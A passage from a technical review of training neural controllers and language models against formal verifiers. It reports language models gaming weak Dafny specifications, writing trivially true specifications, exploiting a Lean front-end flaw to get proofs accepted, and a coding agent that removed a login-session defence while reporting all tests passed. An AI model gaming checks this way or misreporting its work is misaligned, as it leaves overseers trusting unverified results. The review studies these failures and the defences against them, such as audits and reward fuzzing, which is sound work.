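This loss can rank a controller that isn't proved safe above one that is. Suppose the limit is 1 metre on either side. Bounds of −0.9 and 0.9 prove that the car is safe, and their magnitudes add up to 1.8. Bounds of −0.2 and 1.1 don't prove it, but their magnitudes add up to only 1.3, so their loss is lower. The rule for choosing which starting states to train on most often does use the limit, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

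In all four test settings, the trained controllers had higher guaranteed probabilities of safety than those from three other methods, and their rewards remained good. The improvement can't all be attributed to the loss, because the method also concentrates on difficult starting states and gradually lengthens the horizon. The paper's comparison of variants changes the image generator rather than the loss, so it doesn't show how much the loss contributed.

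One setting is a real miniature city with a small car, for which the researchers labelled 400 photographs. They describe their performance tests as simulated trajectories, so it is unclear how often the physical car drove. In the drone setting, the task is to avoid an obstacle, but the safety properties listed in the paper limit altitude and tilt, so a drone could satisfy both and still hit the obstacle.

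### Training the dynamics model for small reachable sets

When engineers have no equations for the plant, they can train a neural network to predict its next state. Some methods, such as Wu and colleagues' verified reinforcement learning, then treat that network as the true plant. Shen and Chou's DiffReach goes further and trains the network itself to have small reachable sets, by adding a penalty on the width of those sets to the network's prediction error.

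The optimiser can now also game the objective by changing the plant model to tighten the bound. Suppose that differences between states grow by 10% per step in the real plant but shrink by 10% per step in the learned model. After 50 steps, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 has grown to 11.7 in the real plant and shrunk to about 0.0005 in the model. Any proof based on that model would be valid for the model, but it would be useless as a guarantee about the real plant.

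The prediction term is meant to prevent this. The model starts from a recorded state and predicts many steps ahead, using each prediction to make the next, and the loss compares the whole sequence with the recording. Later steps have more weight, so errors that grow over time add heavily to the loss. If a model wrongly predicted convergence over a wide range of states, its predictions would not match many of the recordings. The protection is weaker where recordings are sparse and for brief events, such as a robot touching an object. Shen and Chou acknowledge that contact remains difficult for their method.

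The test used 1,000 random starting sets. The models trained for small reachable sets were only slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, and their computed sets were much closer in volume to the sets covered by samples that followed the true dynamics. The closer volumes are reassuring, but they don't guarantee that a computed set contains every state the real system reaches.

The quadrotor's planning model also leaves out a lot. Its state is only the position, so for the same velocity command, it makes the same prediction whether the quadrotor is hovering at a point or passing through it at speed.

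The guarantees therefore hold only for the learned dynamics. If engineers knew a reliable limit on the one-step error, they could enlarge each reachable set by that amount before computing the next. Shen and Chou suggest using conformal prediction to estimate, from held-out data, a limit that holds with a stated probability, but they do not apply it. In simulation, their planner succeeded more often than an ordinary one under large disturbances. Their hardware evidence is a demonstration with the T-shaped object, in which the planner ran about ten times a second.

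### Changing the plant, the simulator and the hardware

None of these methods covers errors that engineers did not think of, so the finished controller also needs tests outside its model. The simplest test is to freeze the controller and vary the mass, drag, motor strength and delay in simulation. This test should use a gradient or random search to find bad combinations, because a controller may tolerate a heavy load and a motor delay separately but not together. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, warn that very wide ranges can harm training by including situations that no controller could handle. During testing the controller is frozen, so wide ranges do no harm and help show where it fails.

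Other vehicles are part of the plant too. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a neural network that drives behind another car. A search based on the verifier's counterexamples found 538 crashes when the front car followed an ordinary driving model and 3,593 when the front car braked as hard as it could. In a separate evaluation with a braking front car, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 cases, although a crash was avoidable from every starting state.

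A more detailed simulator can include flexible parts, motor delays and realistic sensors that would make a proof impractical. A failure there deserves investigation, but success does not guarantee that the controller will work on the real vehicle. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) compares small networks that control a quadrotor alone with networks that correct a conventional controller. The correcting networks did better in a detailed simulation with the manufacturer's model, but the networks acting alone did better on the real quadrotor. The paper attributes this reversal to a mismatch between the conventional controller's model and the actual vehicle.

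The same paper tested only verified controllers on hardware. On a real cart-pole, one of them oscillated persistently at 50 control updates per second and more strongly at 100. Another was severely unstable at 100. A controller can oscillate without exceeding limits on position or angle, so a proof that it stays within those limits is not evidence that it will run smoothly.

Other hardware results are more encouraging but limited. In *ROVER* (2025), a small wheeled robot reached its goal both before and after researchers retrained its controller on verification results, and it took a smoother path after retraining. It still turned more often than in simulation. The researchers had shrunk the course to a quarter of its size and halved the robot's speed, which made the trial easier than the original task. Curcio and colleagues report that their cart-pole and quadrotor controllers outperformed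 the alternatives on hardware, including under severe disturbances. They also found that controllers with larger tested regions transferred better, and they propose the size of that region as a measure of readiness.

### What clean trials prove

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 runs, this chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%, so if none of them fails, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is close to 3/n.

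Hardware trials are usually far too few to support a strong claim. Four of the racing-car controllers completed all ten runs cleanly in the covered hallway, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Two of those four crashed twice in ten runs once the reflections returned. Engineers would need about three million clean runs to show that failures occur less than once in a million runs.

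The limit applies only to the conditions of the trials. If all 3,000 runs took place indoors, it doesn't cover flights in wind. The runs may also not be independent, for example if they all used the same battery and lighting. The limit also holds only if engineers choose the controller before the trials begin. If they test 20 controllers that each fail in 0.1% of runs, the chance that at least one completes 3,000 clean runs is about 64%.

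Curcio and colleagues build this kind of test into training. Their program draws random starting states and disturbances, adds any failure to the training scenarios and starts again. When it finds no failures in a large enough sample, it enlarges the region and repeats the process. The final regions were 6 times as large as mathematically certified ones for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. But the sizes are not directly comparable, because the statistical guarantee permits failures in a small share of cases and a proof permits none.

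### Monitors with a fallback controller

A run-time monitor checks the proof's assumptions while the vehicle operates. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes how the tool ModelPlex derives such monitors by turning the formal model into a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly from current measurements. The monitor can check whether the network's proposed action is safe according to the model and whether the surroundings are behaving as the model allows. If either check fails, a simpler fallback controller takes over.

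For example, if the drone's proof allows a model error of 0.001 per step and the measured position is 0.004 from the prediction, the proof no longer applies. The tolerance also has to include measurement noise, or the drone will constantly switch to its fallback. Mitsch suggests comparing the safety margins in training with those in operation, since a drop could reveal unfamiliar conditions before anything fails. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

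The car-following study provides some evidence that monitoring works. Two versions of the controller had a mechanism that replaces unsafe actions, and both provably avoided crashing into the braking car in front. One of them had no crashes and matched the best rewards both in ordinary traffic and behind the braking car.

The fallback has to be safe from every state in which it might take over, and any guarantee of this also depends on a model. If the real brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the monitor will switch too late. Faulty sensors can also defeat the monitor. On the racing car, a monitor that used the same LiDAR would have detected open space where the wall was, so it would have needed a second kind of sensor, such as a camera or a bumper switch.

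## What happened when language models were trained against proof and program checkers

The controllers in published experiments are small, and gradient descent can change only their weights, so training them is a weak test of whether flaws in a verifier or a property can be exploited. Language models are a harder test because they can write any text, including text that changes what a checker has to prove, and developers have trained them on checkers' verdicts with far more computing power.

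### How a checker becomes a reward

In theorem proving, a language model receives a mathematical statement in a formal language such as Lean and writes a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every logical step, then accepts or rejects the proof. In verified programming, the model receives a specification in a language such as Dafny, or in Rust with the verifier Verus. The specification has preconditions, which limit the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy. The model then writes the code, along with annotations that help the verifier complete the proof, such as loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop repeats).

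In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave their model a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 for anything else. In each round, the model wrote 32 attempts at each of 256 problems. Training then raised the probability of attempts that scored above the average for their problem. As in Wang and Zhu's controller training, no gradient passes through the checker, so the model learns only from differences in reward between its attempts at the same problem.

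A problem teaches the model nothing if every attempt gets the same reward. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the chance of a useful mixture. If each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that they include both a success and a failure is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With eight attempts, this is 99% for p = 0.5 but only 8% for p = 0.01. Hard problems therefore give almost no signal early in training. If a shortcut succeeds more often than an honest solution, most of the early signal comes from the shortcut.

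### Specifications that ask for too little

Tan documents a model that learned such shortcuts during training. The model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 618 programming tasks in Dafny, with 265 others held back for testing. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed verification and 0.1 if it only compiled, but nothing if it changed the specification or used a command that skips the proof. The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Given the partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs passed the verifier at the higher figure.

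Tan then read the programs that the model had written for five of the test tasks over the course of training. They had become short and almost identical from one checkpoint to the next. One specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model wrote a useless program that returned zero. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model wrote a program that called it. That program returns the right answer, but the model earned its reward without writing the algorithm.

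Both programs would pass Tan's stricter test, which requires an unchanged specification and no forbidden commands. The fault was in their specifications, as it was in the property the hovering drone satisfied.

To remove such tasks, Tan had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, score 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. About half (1,149) passed. The table shows results on test tasks before and after filtering.

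| Tasks | Model size | Measure | Before training | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 billion | average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered | 7 billion | average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered, up to four attempts | 30 billion | share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 does not show how much of the original reward came from weak specifications, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new tasks came from a wider range of sources. The thesis summarises the later progress as a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but those figures come from the ends of two runs with different models. The larger model itself improved from 5.4% to 31.1%.

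A model that also writes the specification can write a weak one. *Re:Form* (2025) describes models trained to write specifications for existing Dafny programs and rewarded when the verifier confirmed that the program met the specification. The models learned to write specifications that were trivially true. The remedy was a reward that compared the model's specification with a reference specification, which works only if someone has already written a good one.

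Another remedy is to test whether the specification rejects wrong results. Suppose a program should return the absolute value of a number. For the input −3, the right output is 3, and three wrong ones are 5, 0 and −3. The postcondition "the result is not negative" rejects only −3. If the specification also requires the result to equal the input or its negative, it rejects all three.

*SpecRL* (2026) uses a similar test-based reward for completeness. It also gives no reward to specifications with an impossible precondition or a postcondition that is always true. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes verification can score higher than a meaningful one that fails, and the model may need many updates to recover. The completeness tests are still necessary because the rule would not catch a weak postcondition such as "the result is not negative".

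Lean problem sets have similar faults. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and a machine could certify the fault in 398 of them, such as a false statement or contradictory conditions. These counts include repeats because many versions share problems. In one problem, the formal version of a minimality condition could never hold, so any conclusion followed from it. A model can get credit for such a problem in testing even if it learned no exploit in training, while false statements lower its score because they can't be proved.

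### Assumptions in place of proofs

Verification languages have commands that make the verifier accept a fact without proof. Engineers use them as placeholders while they work on other parts of a program. Adding an axiom in Lean has the same effect. A model that writes its own annotations could use these commands to assume what it was supposed to prove.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed their reward so that a model would gain nothing by doing this. They fix each task's specification before training on it. A separate audit then compares the specification in each returned program with the original, searches for commands that skip a proof, and can overrule the verifier.

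| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof of the original specification | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumption instead of a proof | −2 or lower |

The score includes a bonus of 2 for a complete proof. The description limits this bonus to proofs that leave the specification unchanged, but the printed formula omits that condition. A reimplementation should include it, because otherwise a trivial proof of a changed specification could score 2, more than any honest partial attempt.

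Partial credit can create its own loophole. The verifier splits a proof into obligations, such as showing that a postcondition holds or that the program never reads beyond the end of a list. If the reward were the share of obligations proved, a model could add trivial loop invariants and collect credit for them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore count the obligations in each category before the model starts, then subtract the failures the verifier reports. Suppose a task has two postconditions with a weight of 1 for the category and four safety conditions with a weight of 0.5. A program that fails one of each scores

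(1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 3/4) / 1.5 = 0.58.

When the model writes only the proof, they also take intermediate facts from a reference proof, hide them from the model, and check whether its annotations are strong enough to prove those facts.

With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model went from verifying 66.1% of Dafny test programs to 93.5%. A run that differed only in using a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. Both runs required programs to pass the audit, so the comparison measures the benefit of partial credit, not how often the model would have cheated without the audit. The published figures use the checkpoint that did best on the test tasks, which inflates them somewhat.

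The trained model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on Verus programs, although neither Rust nor Verus appeared in its training. This is evidence that it learned more than quirks of the Dafny verifier.

### The flaw in Lean's front end

Ren and colleagues trained two models, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model solved 13 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, that the larger one had not solved. The researchers reported this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and noted that the smaller model often used certain facts about the sizes of sets.

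Lean users found that some of these proofs were accepted because of a flaw in Lean. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) traced the flaw to Lean's front end, which processes a proof before the kernel checks it. When a proof combined a library-search command with a certain change of type, the front end reported no gap in the proof but never sent the theorem to the kernel. A checking program that looked only for error messages would count the theorem as proved. At least three of the published proofs depended on this flaw, two of them from the smaller model on PutnamBench.

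In the published results with 1,024 attempts per problem, the smaller model solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs directly but only 11 when it reasoned at length first. The larger model did better when it reasoned first, solving 49 problems rather than 16. The difference between the models was a warning sign. It would fit a shortcut that the smaller model used mainly when writing proofs directly, but other explanations are possible.

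The evidence that the model learned the exploit in training is indirect. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model may have learned it while the larger one did not. Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole" that raises their reward. The larger model is a counterexample to that claim if *LeanTree* is right.

According to Rute, compiling every proof again would not have revealed the flaw. The independent checker lean4checker would also have missed it if used on its own, because the missing theorem would never have reached the checker. Having Lean list the axioms behind each theorem would have exposed the flaw, since Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. A checking program therefore has to confirm that the kernel accepted a theorem with the right statement, not just that no error occurred.

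Lean's developers have fixed the flaw. *Prover Agent* (2025) notes that the second version of the DeepSeek paper reports corrected results, and *LeanTree* bans the search command by default. The Lean community has released comparator, which accepts only a short list of axioms and rejects some commands that rely on code outside the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend strict checking in training as well as in the final evaluation, but say comparator would not have addressed this flaw.

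*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the reward program to find loopholes before any model trains on it. Fuzzing means feeding the program many unusual or deliberately wrong answers and looking for any that it accepts. This could avoid wasting an expensive training run, but it cannot prove that no loophole remains.

### Finding contradictory tasks before an agent starts

Coding agents also exploit faulty checks during evaluation, when their weights no longer change. They may have learned this in earlier training, but the evaluations cannot confirm it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to preserve a defence against stolen login sessions, but one of its tests had been deliberately altered to contradict that task. The agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed.

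SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before an agent starts work. A language model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean specification of the intended behaviour. Separately, a language model translates the tests into Lean. Another step connects the two, and Lean tries to prove that no program f can satisfy both:

there is no f such that Spec(f) and Test(f).

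Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated SpecGuard on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, after altering the tests to contradict the task descriptions. The table compares SpecGuard using GPT-5.6 Sol with the same model acting as a judge. The judge read the task and tests, and its verdict was the majority of five attempts.

| Result | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tasks wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
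| Contradictory tasks left undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| Sound tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard detected 57.0% of the contradictions and produced a Lean proof for 51.1%. With Claude Fable 5, it detected 72.8%. If engineers also withheld every undecided task, GPT-5.6 Sol's coverage would rise to about 92%, but they would withhold about 24% of the sound tasks.

On 22 contradictions that had arisen naturally in software projects, SpecGuard found nine, proved eight of them and left twelve undecided.

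A valid Lean proof is useless if the translation is wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 successful proofs by hand and judged 52 of the translations faithful, two weak and six spurious. They also examined 99 wrong verdicts. The step that connects the specification to the tests caused 69% of them, and Lean's proof checking caused none.

### Learned judges fail more gradually

Many developers score answers with a second neural network, called a reward model, instead of a formal checker. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how this fails in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for the true goal and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers for an imitation's score, that score kept rising, while the original model's score rose at first and then fell.

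*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar divergence in mathematics. After about 450 training steps with a fine-tuned neural judge, the training reward diverged from the score given by GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o score later fell sharply. This divergence did not occur with a fixed, rule-based answer checker. GPT-4o can also misjudge answers, but the model was not trained on its scores.

A fixed program can still be too lenient. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares an exact reward with seven degraded versions, each with a fault at one stage of the calculation. The tasks involve applying written policies and don't include formal proofs. Training on one overly lenient version gave a lower true reward than training on the exact one in every replication, and significantly lower in most. Another lenient version reduced the true reward even more. Most studies have no exact reward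 for comparison, so they can only estimate this loss.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team concludes from work on coding agents that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so verification has to improve with them. This is plausible for the rewards they studied, which include software tests, scoring guides and AI judges, but too strong for sound proofs, because even a more capable model cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. It can only get better at exploiting weaknesses outside the proof, such as a weak specification, a permitted assumption or a flaw in the checking program.

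### What carries over to controllers

A controller network outputs only actions, so it cannot rewrite the property, add an axiom or choose which commands the verifier runs. When engineers train only the controller and keep the property and plant model fixed, training cannot slip in an extra assumption. The property may still be too weak, and the verifier may still contain errors.

Training the energy-like function V alongside the controller restores some of this freedom. Training can raise V over most of the box, which exempts those states from the Lyapunov condition, much as an almost impossible precondition exempts most inputs from a program's specification.

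Banning all changes to V would not work. A programming task comes with a complete specification, so any change to it is suspect, but nobody knows beforehand exactly which states a quadrotor can recover from, and training may be right to exclude some states. The loss in Shi and colleagues' method treats excluding a recoverable state the same as excluding an unrecoverable one. Listing in advance the states that the region must contain at least identifies some exclusions that are never acceptable.

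Shen and Chou train the plant model for small reachable sets, which creates another way to game the objective, because training can shrink the sets by making the model less accurate. SpecRL gives no reward if the language model alters the program whose specification it is writing. When a plant model has to be learned from data, engineers can't keep it fixed from the start, but they can freeze it before they train the controller and test it on recordings that neither training stage used.

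Ma, Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model to repair real software and prove a property of a simplified Python model of the repaired behaviour. The difference between the simplified model and the software is similar to that between a plant model and a real vehicle. Better proofs about the simplified model did not reliably bring better repairs. Without a second model to help with proofs, the share of complete proofs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, while the share of repairs that passed the project's own tests went from 62.4% to 68.8% with no clear trend over training. With the helper, both shares clearly rose.

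The two kinds of training also search differently. A language model tries many separate texts and can find, by chance, a rare combination of commands that exploits a flaw, as apparently happened in Lean. Gradient descent on a controller is less likely to reach such an isolated flaw. The language-model cases are evidence that optimisation can find gaps in formal checks, but they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen with controllers.

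The controller has an advantage over a theorem-proving model once training ends, because the final proof covers the controller itself. Lean checks only the model's individual answers, so if the model has learned to exploit a loophole, every later answer needs a check without that loophole.

This separation is lost if engineers let a coding agent write the property, the plant model or the verifier's settings. The agent can then change what the verifier checks, even though the controller cannot. Engineers should write or review those files themselves, lock them before training and confirm they are unchanged before accepting a proof.
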